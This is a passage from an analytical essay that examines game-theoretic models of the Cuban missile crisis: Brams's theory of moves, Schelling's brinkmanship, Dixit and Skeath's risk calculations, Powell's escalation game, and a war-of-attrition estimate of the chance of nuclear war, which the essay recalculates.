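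There is some evidence that the two leaders saw the crisis as one round in a longer contest. Kennedy believed he had looked weak when he met Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and Brams and Kilgour think he probably wanted to show resolve after that and the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev told his son that Kennedy would "make a fuss" about the missiles and then agree to them. Khrushchev also hoped to use the missiles to bargain over Berlin.

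But threat power fits this game poorly, because Brams ranks a strike on missiles that the Soviets insist on keeping as the best outcome for the United States. A threat that a side would want to carry out is believable without any special power. Threat power would be more useful in a game like Chicken, where Kennedy dreads a strike.

### Deception, changed preferences and an ordinary tree

Brams has also explained the compromise with more standard methods. Zagare summarises three such accounts from Brams's 1985 book *Superpower Games*.

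In one explanation, Khrushchev deceived the Americans by suggesting that the compromise was his favourite outcome. Swapping the Soviet ranks for the compromise and for keeping the missiles under a blockade makes the compromise (3, 4). Neither side can then gain by switching strategy, so the compromise is a Nash equilibrium in the game the Americans thought they were playing. The weakness of this explanation is that if Khrushchev was only pretending, he would still have preferred to keep his missiles once the Americans relaxed.

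In another account, Khrushchev's preferences "deteriorated" during the crisis until the compromise really was his best outcome. The Presidium's notes fit this account better, since he proposed the withdrawal to his own colleagues, whom he had no reason to deceive, before he made Kennedy any offer. The notes do not show whether he had come to want something different or had only become more afraid of an attack. Brams's theory assumes that each side knows the other's preferences, so a modeller who uses it cannot attribute the change to better information and has to change how Khrushchev ranked the outcomes. The change was also not steady, since he demanded more on 27 October.

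The remaining account is an ordinary game tree in which the compromise is subgame perfect. With Alternative's payoff ranks, a tree with only a few branches produces this result, as shown above.

Counting the prediction game that Brams and Kilgour proposed in 2017, there are seven explanations that start from roughly the same payoff table and end in compromise. Brams and Kilgour state that theirs does not rely on the theory of moves. Because all seven lead to the same outcome, choosing among them requires evidence about what the leaders knew and feared. So far, that evidence counts against deception and repeated circling.

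### Moves that nobody could make

In Brams's tables, each side can always undo what it has done. When the Soviets move first, one step has them bringing missiles back to Cuba after withdrawing them and after an American air strike. Brams raises this problem but answers that the step doesn't affect the result, because even if the Soviets can't take it, the Americans at the compromise still choose between a payoff of 3 for stopping and 2 for bombing departing missiles.

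His answer works less well when the United States moves first. If we again assume that the Soviets can't bring the missiles back, play reaches the compromise by way of an air strike. The compromise is the end of the chain, so the Americans would move to it from (2, 2). Knowing this, the Soviets would withdraw after a strike to get 3, and the Americans would strike at the start for the same reason.

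Brams replies that the Soviets would still start the process, because this spares both sides the strike. That is sensible reasoning for a Soviet leader, but it contradicts the rule that only the final cell has a payoff. Under that rule the Soviets get 3 whether or not American planes bomb them first, so they have no reason to start the process before a strike. The theory then predicts an air strike, because its rules say that a move prevails over staying.

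The result therefore depends on which moves the modeller treats as irreversible.

| What the players cannot do | Outcome if the US moves first | Outcome if the Soviets move first |
|---|---|---|
| No limits (Brams's game) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Soviets cannot bring missiles back | (3, 3), after a strike | (3, 3) |
| Soviets cannot bring missiles back, US cannot undo a strike | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Soviets cannot withdraw missiles after a strike, because none are left | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |

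The third row favors Brams's account most, and it is probably the most realistic if a strike would have missed some of the missiles. The Soviets again compare 3 with 2, so they withdraw first. In the last row, the strike destroys all the missiles. The United States gets 4 by attacking and only 3 by waiting, so it has no reason to give the Soviets time to withdraw, yet Kennedy gave them time. This mismatch comes from the rank Brams assigns to a successful strike. If the compromise were the best American outcome, the United States would gain by waiting.

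### The ban on going round in circles

Brams defends the rule against returning to the start by asking why players would move away from a state only to come back to it. Brams and Ismail add that cycling has drawbacks, including the "psychic energy" the players use up. That is reasonable, but it again makes the intermediate moves matter in a theory that assigns payoffs only to the final outcome. If psychic energy used along the way counts, then an air strike carried out along the way should count too.

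The ban on cycling may also be unrealistic. The Macmillan chapter admits this, citing the Arab-Israeli conflict as an example of opponents who keep returning to the same positions, and offers the rules for moving power instead. The ban makes little difference to the analysis of the missile crisis. In Alternative it applies only when the Soviets consider leaving the compromise, and even without it they would gain nothing by moving through the other outcomes and back.

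The rule that a player can't move twice in a row matters more, because it prevents the Soviets from withdrawing, seeing the Americans stop and then changing their minds. Other theorists have studied rules that allow such backtracking. Kennedy's demand for verification shows that the possibility of backtracking mattered in 1962. The theory can cover it only by starting a new game at the compromise, where the fear of another strike keeps the Soviets in place.

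### What happened before 22 October

Zagare likes the theory of moves and has used it in his own work on deterrence. The theory is simple, needs only ordinal payoffs and looks further ahead than Fraser and Hipel's method. His main complaint is that Brams's analysis starts too late. By 22 October the missiles were in Cuba and Kennedy had chosen the blockade, so Brams can't explain why either happened.

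Zagare attributes the theory's limitations to its reliance on two-by-two games. When he wrote in 2014, nobody had successfully defined nonmyopic equilibrium for games in which the players have more than two strategies each, so an analyst could study only four outcomes at a time. A model that let the United States choose among doing nothing, blockading and striking would already be too large.

Brams and Ismail partly answer this by extending the idea to finite games of any size. They argue that every such game has at least one nonmyopic equilibrium that no other outcome beats for both sides. But one can know that such an equilibrium exists without being able to find it, and they still rely on the two-by-two tables to analyze the crisis itself.

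A bigger table would not solve the whole problem, because the theory does not model learning. The Soviets misjudged American preferences when they sent the missiles, but Brams's calculations, which start from 22 October, assume that each side knows the other's preferences. Between those two points, the Soviets must have learned what the Americans wanted.

### Stone's attack and Brams's defence

The most hostile critique came from the political scientist Randall Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*. Supporters claimed that the theory of moves explained the structure of games from within and offered new ways to analyse repeated dealings. Stone assessed these claims using ordinary game theory and called the theory "fundamentally flawed". He also re-examined several recent articles that had used it, arguing that the theory had been forced onto their cases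 and that ordinary game theory could model their accounts more closely.

Brams replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* with *Response to Randall Stone* (2001). He accused Stone of wanting to restore an orthodoxy, misunderstanding the theory and having mistaken ideas about how to test a scientific theory. He also proposed a new use for the theory of moves, studying path dependence, where the outcome depends on the route taken. He argued that this could help explain why people make apparently irrational choices that leave them worse off at first.

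The Soviet withdrawal in Alternative is such a choice, since it takes the Soviets from 4 to 3. But Stone's general complaint applies well here. The short tree earlier in this section gives the same explanation with standard tools, and it shows explicitly that the turn passes to the Americans if the Soviets do nothing. In Brams's version, that step comes from a convention added to the rules. His version does give a reason why the Americans would let the Soviets go first, which the tree assumes. That reason depends on the ranks being right, and it fails if a strike would have destroyed all the missiles.

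## Threats that leave something to chance

Howard's retaliatory rule and Brams's ranking both depend on an American president who would attack rather than let the missiles stay. Thomas Schelling's work suggests what a president who dreaded the war that might follow could do. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, because the country that carried it out would also suffer terribly. But a president who would never choose such a war might take a step that makes it slightly more likely, and an opponent who sees this has reason to be afraid.

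### A slope instead of a cliff

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that a promise has to be carried out when it works, so nobody should promise more than necessary, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. An oversized threat would therefore do no harm if it were certain to work, but it never is, because the threatener may have misjudged what the other side wants, the message may not have got through, or the other side may have already committed itself. If the only available threat is enormous, the threatener can shrink it by threatening a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster.

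In a threat that leaves something to chance, the uncertainty has to come from something the threatener doesn't control, such as a false alarm, an officer who panics or a government that can't predict its own behaviour. A player who says only "I may or may not do it" has kept the choice for itself, and its opponent will guess that it will back out when the moment comes. Schelling thought that even sensible governments can't predict their own behaviour in a crisis, when a decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies they have finished.

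Schelling defined *brinkmanship* as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, where nobody can say exactly when a person will fall. Brinkmanship means going some way down the slope while roped to an opponent, so that the opponent has to worry about slipping too.

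Threats that leave something to chance matter most when one side wants the other to undo something. A player can deter an opponent by setting up a threat and waiting, but making an opponent act usually requires starting something unpleasant and continuing it until the opponent complies. A player cannot sensibly do this with a certain disaster, but can with a small risk of one. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day until the Soviets meet the owner's demands, and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. If one number in a hundred were fatal, the chance of war within thirteen days would be about 12%.

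### What Schelling wrote about Cuba

The book appeared two years before the crisis, so its examples come from places such as Berlin and the Chinese island of Quemoy. Schelling discusses Cuba in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he coined the word *compellence* for threats meant to make an opponent act. American warnings had failed to deter the Soviets from installing missiles, partly because nothing would happen automatically if they did. Kennedy then had the harder job of compelling them to remove the missiles.

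Schelling admired the blockade because it left the next move to the Soviets, which turned the task of compelling them into something like deterrence. The Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its ships should risk a collision, and it found turning them back tolerable. Schelling thought it lucky that such a step was available.

Schelling also discussed Kennedy's promise of "a full retaliatory response" to any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. He treated it as the same kind of threat as Khrushchev's 1959 warning to the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly "automatically" in a war over Berlin. Kennedy's threat was hard to reconcile with his administration's policy of proportionate response, but Schelling still thought it believable, because even a president who promised restraint could not have guaranteed it after a nuclear explosion in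 North America.

Schelling credited the American success only partly to shared risk. He called American tactical superiority in the Caribbean crucial. He gave equal weight to both sides' habit of treating the quarrel as a Caribbean one, which discouraged the Soviets from responding with a blockade of some other island. He knew only of a widespread suspicion that the missiles in Turkey had been part of a bargain.

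Schelling also saw that compellence requires a believable promise to stop. He wrote that once the missiles had left Cuba, the Americans might have second thoughts about the anti-aircraft batteries and keep up the blockade until those were gone too. The Americans did almost exactly this with the IL-28 bombers.

Zagare points out that Schelling's preface described his examples as illustrations of tactics, and that readers have to piece together an explanation of the crisis from several passages. In the assembled version, the crisis is a game of Chicken, in which a driver can win by committing first or by frightening the other with a rising risk of collision. In this version, Kennedy did this with the blockade and Khrushchev lost his nerve. Another passage from the book, which Zagare cites, supports this reading. Schelling concedes there that the blockade could not have led straight to general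 war, but he treats the danger of an unintended one as real. The assembled version leaves out the Caribbean and gives less weight than Schelling did to the advantage of leaving the next move to the Soviets.

### Choosing the size of the risk

*Brinkmanship*, a textbook chapter by Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath, who later helped write the 2023 study of the crisis, puts Schelling's idea into numbers. It uses the same payoffs as the Georgia slides and, like them, allows for two types of Soviet leadership.

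| Outcome | United States | Soft Soviets | Hard Soviets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Nuclear war | −10 | −8 | −4 |

With these payoffs, threatening certain war if the Soviets refuse to back down is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that their leaders are hard-liners is below 3/11. Dixit and Skeath treat Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war, between one in three and even, as his estimate of *p*. That range is above 3/11, so in their model a plain ultimatum was too dangerous.

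In the next version of the model, the United States can make a smaller threat by fixing a probability *q* in advance. If the Soviets defy the threat, war breaks out with probability *q*, and with probability 1 − *q* the United States gives up and the missiles stay. The president has no further say once the Soviets have defied him, so he can't back down.

Soft leaders who defy the threat can expect

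−8*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 10*q*.

They get −4 if they withdraw, so they withdraw only if *q* is above 0.6. Hard leaders expect 2 − 6*q* from defiance, which is never below −4. Withdrawal gives them −8, so they defy every threat.

The United States must also be able to bear the risk. If *q* is large enough to move soft leaders, the United States gets 1 from them and −2 − 8*q* from hard ones. A threat is better than accepting the missiles if

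*p*(−2 − 8*q*) + (1 − *p*) > −2,

which simplifies to *q* < 0.375(1 − *p*)/*p*. The more likely the Soviets are to be hard, the less risk the United States can take.

| Probability *p* of hard leaders | Risk needed to move soft leaders | Most risk the US can bear | Threats that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | any risk above 0.60, including certain war |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
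| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | none |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 | none |

The two limits meet at *p* = 5/13, or about 0.385. Below 3/11, or about 0.27, the United States could threaten certain war, although a threat carrying a 60% chance of war would move soft leaders just as well and do less harm against hard ones. Between 0.27 and 0.385, only a partial threat is worth making. Above 0.385, no threat is.

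The result is a special case of a formula in Schelling's 1960 book. He showed that the risk must lie between 1/(1 + *X*) and (1 − *P*)/(*PY*), where *P* is the probability that the threat fails whatever its size. *X* is how much worse disaster is than yielding for the threatened side, divided by what that side loses by yielding. For soft Soviet leaders, war is 4 points worse than withdrawal, and withdrawal is 6 points worse than keeping the missiles, so *X* is 2/3. *Y* is how much worse disaster is for the threatener than the other side's refusal to yield, divided by what the threatener gains if the other side yields. For the Americans, war is 8 points worse than accepting the missiles, and a Soviet withdrawal is 3 points better, so *Y* is 8/3. These values give the two limits above.

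### How far to trust the numbers

Dixit and Skeath show how easily a president could miss the narrow range of risks that are both effective and acceptable. Suppose Kennedy believes that *p*, the probability that the Soviet leaders are hard-line, is 0.35, and he chooses a risk of 0.65, which is within that range. If an aggressive general such as LeMay pushes the real risk up to 0.8, or if *p* is really 0.4, the threat is more dangerous than Kennedy would accept. If soft leaders value withdrawal at −5 instead of −4, it takes a risk of 0.7 to make them withdraw, so his threat fails.

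Reading Kennedy's estimate as *p* also favors the model. War in the model requires both hard leaders and an unlucky draw, so its chance is *p* × *q*, which is at most 3/11 for any threat the Americans can tolerate. A president with these payoffs who put the chance of war at one in three would have left the missiles where they were.

The 60% figure is also hard to reconcile with the timing. Dixit and Skeath suggest that Kennedy's television speech carried a risk of roughly 1% and that the start of the blockade raised it slightly. Under their payoffs, soft leaders would have left the missiles in place at that level of risk. Yet the Presidium agreed in principle to withdraw them the day after the blockade began.

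Much of this problem disappears if the model makes war worse. Suppose war is worth −100 to the Americans and to soft Soviet leaders, with everything else as before. Soft leaders then withdraw once the risk is above 6/102, or about 6%. The Americans can make a threat of certain war only if *p* is below 3/101, or about 3%, but they can make a partial threat as long as *p* is below about 34%. Schelling's idea therefore becomes more useful as the payoffs become more like those of a real nuclear war.

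The assumption about hard leaders is more difficult to defend. They prefer nuclear war to taking their missiles home, so no threat can make them withdraw. If they merely disliked withdrawal more than soft leaders did, valuing it at −6, say, and war still at −8, a risk of war above 0.8 would make both types withdraw. A threat of certain war would then always work and never have to be carried out. In this model, a partial threat is better only if some leaders cannot be deterred. Schelling noticed that his own formula similarly sorts burglars, as he put it, into those who steal for money and those who steal for fun. If burglars varied by degrees, a bigger threat would deter more of them, and the threatener would have to weigh the extra success against the extra danger.

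The model also assumes that the danger disappears if the Soviets comply. Schelling worried that a threat might go off before the other side had time to obey, like a gun in a nervous hand. Suppose the United States threatens a 60% risk, and that there is a 6% chance of war before either type of leadership can respond. The Americans can then expect

0.06 × (−10) + 0.94 × (1 − 7.8*p*),

which is better than −2 only if *p* is below about 0.32. That small leak is enough to put the threat out of reach at Kennedy's lowest figure of one in three.

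Dixit and Skeath argue that, given this uncertainty, a president should start with a small risk and raise it step by step. In their account, the steps were the speech, the blockade and then leaked news of bombing plans. The president stops when the Soviets withdraw or when he can't tolerate any more risk, unless war breaks out first. They call this "Chicken in real time", and the 2023 study models it day by day, with both sides deciding when to give way.

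Raising the risk also requires a deadline, since an opponent can defeat a compellent threat by stalling. When the Soviet delegate at the UN refused to say whether there were missiles in Cuba, Adlai Stevenson said he would wait for an answer "until hell freezes over". Dixit and Skeath call this superb debating and terrible strategy, because the Soviets wanted time to finish the sites. Kennedy had seen the danger of delay on 22 October, and by the 25th Bundy was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". The blockade had no deadline, but on the 27th Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin for an answer within about a day.

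### Powell's game of escalation

In the textbook game, only the United States creates risk, and the missiles are already in Cuba. The political scientist Robert Powell dropped both restrictions. His *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a crisis between countries capable of mutually assured destruction, and he developed the approach further the next year. According to Zagare, Powell's work formalized Schelling's idea, answering critics who had complained that it lacked a formal statement.

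The first player can accept the status quo, escalate or attack. If it escalates, the other player faces similar choices. A player that gives in loses, and an attack by either side ends the game in disaster. If both keep escalating, the game continues until one gives in or events get out of control. Every escalation creates some risk of all-out war that neither player can undo.

The moves fit 1962 fairly well. The Soviets escalated by sending missiles, the Americans escalated with the blockade, and the Soviets gave in. The game allows for the original Soviet gamble and a limited American response, both of which the textbook tree omits.

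Powell found that a crisis, meaning a challenge that meets resistance, can occur only if the players are unsure of each other's values. If each knew how much risk the other would accept, both could work out who would give in first. A challenger who expected to lose would not make the challenge, and a defender who expected to lose would give in immediately.

Uncertainty changes this because a small hope of winning can justify one more step. Take the textbook payoffs, and suppose that each act of resistance carries a 10% risk of war. Soft Soviet leaders who resist once and then give up if it doesn't work can expect

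0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × (2*c* − 4(1 − *c*)) = −4.4 + 5.4*c*,

where *c* is the chance that the Americans back down. Giving in immediately is worth −4, so it pays to resist if *c* is above about 7%. The same sum for the Americans requires a 30% chance that the Soviets will back down. Two governments that each had reasonable hopes could therefore both escalate, even though one of them was bound to be disappointed.

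Many analysts had assumed that the more resolute side wins such a contest. They measured resolve by *critical risk*, the greatest danger of war that a side would run rather than give in. In Powell's model, the less resolute side sometimes wins, and some states are more likely to escalate when their adversary is more resolute. The less resolute side can win because its opponent has to judge its resolve from its actions, and may back down for fear that it is more resolute than it really is.

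With the textbook's numbers, soft Soviet leaders would run a risk of up to 60% to keep their missiles, but the Americans would run a risk of at most 27% to remove them. By this measure the Soviets were more resolute, yet they gave way. In the textbook game they give way because only the Americans can set the risk and nobody can change it afterwards. In Powell's game they might give way because they had overestimated the Americans' resolve.

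### Adding an offer to the threat

Zagare's main objection is that these games cannot end in compromise. Once a crisis is under way in Powell's model or in Dixit and Skeath's, either one side wins or disaster strikes. Zagare believes that the Cuban crisis ended in a political bargain, so he concludes that fear of losing control cannot adequately explain it.

The objection works against these particular models but is weaker against Schelling's idea, since the players can't reach a compromise only because the models don't include one as an option. Dixit and Skeath describe the no-invasion pledge and the Jupiter missiles in their history of the crisis but leave both out of the game.

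It is easy to put them back. Suppose the United States combines its threat with concessions that are worth 2 points to soft Soviet leaders and cost the Americans half a point. Withdrawal is now worth −2 to those leaders instead of −4, and the Americans get 0.5 from it instead of 1. Soft leaders withdraw if 2 − 10*q* is below −2, so a risk of 40% is enough where they previously needed 60%. The Americans can bear the risk if

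*q* < 0.3125(1 − *p*)/*p*,

and the two limits now meet at a *p* of about 0.44 instead of 0.385. The United States can make a milder threat against a more dangerous opponent, and the game ends in a bargain that both sides accept under a shared risk of war.

This works only if the side making the concessions gives up little. If they lower the American payoff by a full point, the limits meet at 0.385 again, as they would with no offer, although the risk needed is still lower. If they lower it by more, the range of *p* in which a threat is worth making shrinks. The Jupiter missiles fit the condition, since the Americans already planned to replace them.

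The repair is incomplete because only the Americans can propose terms, which the Soviets then accept or refuse. Both sides actually made offers, and an offer can reveal fear. Khrushchev demanded more on 27 October, and Dixit and Skeath trace his confidence to two signs of American caution. The navy had boarded only one freighter, the *Marucla*, and let it continue after a brief inspection. The columnist Walter Lippmann had also suggested in print that the two countries trade their missiles in Turkey and Cuba. If signs of caution lead an opponent to ask for more, each side has a reason to hold back concessions. Kennedy made his best offer on the same evening as his sharpest threat. A model in which both players can make offers as well as escalate might explain that combination, but neither Powell's game nor the textbook's does.

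### Risk that nobody measured out

The historical objection is that Kennedy was not playing Schelling's game. Zagare quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who read the transcripts of the White House meetings and concluded that "no one wanted to keep upping the ante" to outdo the Soviets in resolve. He also quotes the journalist and historian Michael Dobbs, who says Kennedy saw the blockade as a chance "to buy time for a negotiated settlement". Zagare adds that Snyder and Diesing found no use of such tactics in the sixteen crises they studied. He grants that missing evidence doesn't settle the matter, so he puts more weight on the argument about compromise.

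Trachtenberg and Dobbs have a good case against Schlesinger's picture of a precise, calculating president, but a weaker one against the claim that danger influenced the two governments. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat of this kind may exist "whether we realize it or not", because the precautions governments take in a crisis can make an accident more likely. He thought the idea important even if the United States never used it on purpose. Trachtenberg also concludes, in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis* (1985), that the nuclear balance mattered in 1962.

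The clearest case of uncalibrated risk is on the American side. From 16 to 20 October, Soviet leaders didn't know that Kennedy had found the missiles, so they can't have been adjusting any threat to influence his advisers. Yet the danger of nuclear retaliation, which Kim and Martín traced through the advisers' meetings, held the Americans back from an air strike.

That was deterrence. It is harder to say whether uncalibrated risk could also have compelled Khrushchev to withdraw. The crisis involved plenty of such risk. According to Dixit and Skeath, the navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures despite McNamara's instructions to be gentler. LeMay, without telling Kennedy, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points to where Soviet radar would see them. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. In Cuba, the Soviet commander's deputy ordered the other U-2 shot down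 while the commander was away from his desk. On 27 October, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

A risk can put pressure on leaders only if they know about it. The submarine story became public in 2002, so it belongs in any estimate of how dangerous the crisis was, but it can't have put pressure on either leader. The U-2 was shot down two days after the Presidium decided in principle to withdraw, so the shootdown can't explain that decision. It may help to explain why Khrushchev dropped his demand about Turkey so quickly on the 28th.

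Zagare also cites Stephen Quackenbush's objection that Schelling's theory depends on the possibility of accidental war, and adds that there is no historical example of one. That absence would not be surprising if each crisis carried a risk of a few per cent, but it would be much harder to explain if each carried the 60% risk that soft leaders need in the textbook model.

Khrushchev seems to have been thinking mainly of a deliberate American attack on Cuba, since he raised his demands once he began to doubt that it would come. Schelling had argued in 1960 that a threat of limited war gets part of its force from the chance that the fighting will spread. The threat to invade an island full of Soviet troops and nuclear weapons is a good example, even though Khrushchev's reaction, taken alone, makes it look like an ordinary threat that worked. Kennedy could decide whether to attack, but neither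 he nor Khrushchev could be sure of controlling what came next.

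## The crisis as a war of attrition

In Dixit and Skeath's textbook game, only the Americans create risk and the Soviets reply once. In a later study with David McAdams, they let both sides hold out day after day while the danger grows. Economists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. Staying in exposes both sides to loss, and whoever stays in longer wins.

### The rules

The game has thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October. Each day the two leaders decide at the same time whether to concede or defy. A leader who concedes alone loses *L* and the other gains *W*. If both concede, each gets 0. If neither concedes, nuclear war breaks out with probability *p*, in which case each leader loses *C*. Otherwise the game goes on to the next day, when *p* is higher. On the last day *p* is 1.

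The owner of Schelling's roulette wheel chooses the odds. In the war of attrition, a leader can escape the danger only by conceding, and neither leader can change *p*. Dixit and colleagues defend this last assumption with evidence that Kennedy and Khrushchev had very poor control over the risk at any moment.

Both leaders know *W*, *L* and the whole schedule of risks. Each also knows his own *C*, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A leader whose *C* is below *L* prefers war to losing, so he never concedes.

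### When to give way

Dixit and colleagues look for an equilibrium with a threshold for each day. Leaders whose *C* is above the threshold concede that day, and the others hold on. The thresholds fall over time, so the longer the crisis lasts, the tougher the leaders who are still in it. Here *T*(*n*) is the threshold on day *n*, and *W* and *L* equal 1, as in the study.

Start with the last day, *N*. An opponent who is still defying has a cost somewhere between 0 and yesterday's threshold, *T*(*N* − 1), so the chance *q* that it concedes today is 1 − *T*(*N*)/*T*(*N* − 1). A leader with cost *C* can expect

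concede: −(1 − *q*)

defy: *q* − (1 − *q*)*C*.

These are equal when *C* = 1/(1 − *q*), which is *T*(*N* − 1)/*T*(*N*). A leader exactly at the threshold has *C* = *T*(*N*), so

*T*(*N* − 1) = *T*(*N*)².

If the crisis lasts one day and costs run up to 10, the threshold is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Each side defies with probability 0.316, and the chance of war is 0.316², or 10%.

On an earlier day, defiance risks war only with probability *p*, and otherwise leads to tomorrow. A leader exactly at today's threshold will be above tomorrow's and will concede then. That costs 1 unless the opponent concedes on the same day, so the expected loss is *T*(*n* + 1)/*T*(*n*). Defiance today is therefore worth

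*q* − (1 − *q*)[*pC* + (1 − *p*)*T*(*n* + 1)/*T*(*n*)].

Setting this equal to −(1 − *q*) and putting *C* = *T*(*n*) gives

*T*(*n* − 1) = *p* *T*(*n*)² + (1 − *p*) *T*(*n* + 1).

One can solve the game by guessing the last threshold, working back to the start, and adjusting the guess until the figure for the day before the crisis equals the maximum cost.

### A crisis of three days

Suppose the crisis can last three days, with risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on successive days, and costs run up to 10. If the third day's threshold is *x*, the second day's is *x*² and the first day's is 0.5*x*⁴ + 0.5*x*. Working back one more step must give the maximum cost of 10, so *x* is about 1.94.

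| Day | Risk if neither concedes | Threshold | Chance that each side, if still in, concedes | Chance that the game gets this far | Chance that war breaks out on this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 8.12 | 19% | 100% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.78 | 53% | 59% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.94 | 49% | 6% | 1.7% |

The last column adds up to about 15%. Most of the danger comes early, even though the daily risk is lowest then, because one side has usually given way by the third day.

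A higher daily risk can make the whole crisis safer. If the first day's risk is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first threshold drops to about 6.1, so more leaders concede at once and the overall chance of war falls to about 13%. This works only if the leaders know the risk is higher. If the true risk on the first day is 0.1 but both leaders believe it is 0.05, neither concedes on the first day, whatever its cost, and the overall chance of war rises to about 20%.

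### The thirteen-day numbers

For 1962, Dixit and colleagues set the maximum cost at 10, which gave each side's leader a one-in-ten chance of being someone who would never concede. They put the daily risk at 1% on 16 October, when some advisers wanted immediate action, and raised it gradually to 20% on the 24th, then steeply to 75% on the 27th. They set it at 100% on the 28th, reasoning that American invasion plans would have gone into effect if Khrushchev had not yielded.

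The table shows eight of the thirteen days. The first three columns of figures and the paper's running total come from the 2019 version. The chance of reaching each day and the last column follow from that version's thresholds.

| October | Risk if neither concedes | Threshold | Chance of war that day, if reached | Chance that the game gets this far | Chance of war so far, in the paper | Chance of war so far, recalculated |
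|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 18 | 4% | 7.97 | 3.1% | 80% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.92 | 4.5% | 41% | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 7.3% | 20% | 18.6% | 12.5% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 13.4% | 7% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 29.9% | 2% | 45.6% | 16.1% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 46.4% | 0.5% | 53.1% | 16.3% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 70.6% | 0.1% | 58.3% | 16.4% |

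The study's best-known result is the 58.3% figure. Dixit and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2019 version that the probability of nuclear war "got as high as 60%" during the thirteen days, and they repeat this in the 2023 revision. The 58.3% is neither the overall chance of war in their game nor a probability that assumes nobody conceded.

One rule reproduces their running total to within about a tenth of a percentage point. It multiplies the chance that there has been no war so far by the chance that the game survived the previous day, then applies today's risk to the result. But "no war so far" includes cases in which someone conceded days ago. The total accounts for yesterday's and today's concessions but not earlier ones, so it continues to add a risk of war for crises that have already ended.

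If every concession counts, the overall chance of war is about 16%. If nobody ever conceded, the chance would be about 96% by the end of 27 October and 100% the next day. A crisis that had already reached the 27th would have about a 57% chance of ending in war. That figure is close to the published one only by coincidence.

A 16% chance of nuclear war is still terrible, but the correction changes what the model implies about 1962. In the model, only about one crisis in 190 lasts until 27 October. The real crisis did, so either both leaders were extraordinarily tough or the model is wrong somewhere.

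### How tough the leaders must have been

If Khrushchev held out until 28 October and then conceded, as Dixit and colleagues assume, his cost of nuclear war must have been between 1.19 and 1.42, where losing the confrontation costs 1. Nuclear war would then have been at most 42% worse for him than a humiliating withdrawal. Dixit and colleagues also offer a milder reading, in which the Presidium really decided to give way on 22 October and its cost was about 4.3. The Presidium's notes first show Khrushchev proposing withdrawal on 25 October, which would put his cost between 2.3 and 2.9.

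All these numbers are hard to believe. In Meduza's interview *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko says that nuclear war was never an option for Khrushchev. When Castro raised the idea of a first strike in a letter of 26 October, Khrushchev was horrified and talked for days about how mad it was.

The study mentions another possibility, that both sides underestimated the risk until the last two days. The three-day example shows how this could keep leaders in the game too long. This possibility also fits the record better, because some of the most dangerous events took place without either leader's knowledge.

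The game's start date is a smaller problem. Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles until Kennedy's speech on 22 October, so he had no reason to concede during the first six days. Starting the game on the 22nd, with the same daily risks and the full range of costs, lowers the overall chance of war only to about 14%. The game still reaches the 27th less than 1% of the time.

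### What went wrong on 27 October

That Saturday's events are the main evidence for the steep rise in risk. The study's title comes from Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, who told the other advisers that day, "We haven't got but one more day."

A U-2 on its way to the North Pole was the first to get into trouble. National Security Archive (2008) reconstructs the flight from research by the journalist Michael Dobbs. Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and around noon he strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept him but could not reach him. The Americans sent up two fighters armed with nuclear warheads to bring him home.

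The US Air Force followed the flight by listening to Soviet air defence traffic, but did not tell McNamara until 1:41 p.m., when Maultsby was already gliding back towards Alaska without fuel. Khrushchev wrote in his letter of 28 October that the plane could easily have passed for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

The other U-2 was over Cuba. A companion posting, National Security Archive (2008), gives the recollections of General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces on the island. The night before, Castro had persuaded the Soviet generals to turn on their air defence radars. An American ship detected the signals shortly after midnight, but the air force sent Major Rudolf Anderson anyway. Garbuz feared that Anderson had photographed the missile positions. At the time, the Soviets were moving nuclear cruise missiles to within about 15 miles of the American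 base at Guantánamo Bay.

Garbuz and General Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, could not find their superior, General Issa Pliyev, and had no time to consult Moscow. Grechko said, "let's take responsibility ourselves", and a missile battery killed Anderson. Moscow does not seem to have minded much. The next morning, the defence minister reported that the aim was to keep the photographs out of American hands (Malinovsky 1962). A translator's note says that, according to Russian sources, Malinovsky's later message to Pliyev was mild.

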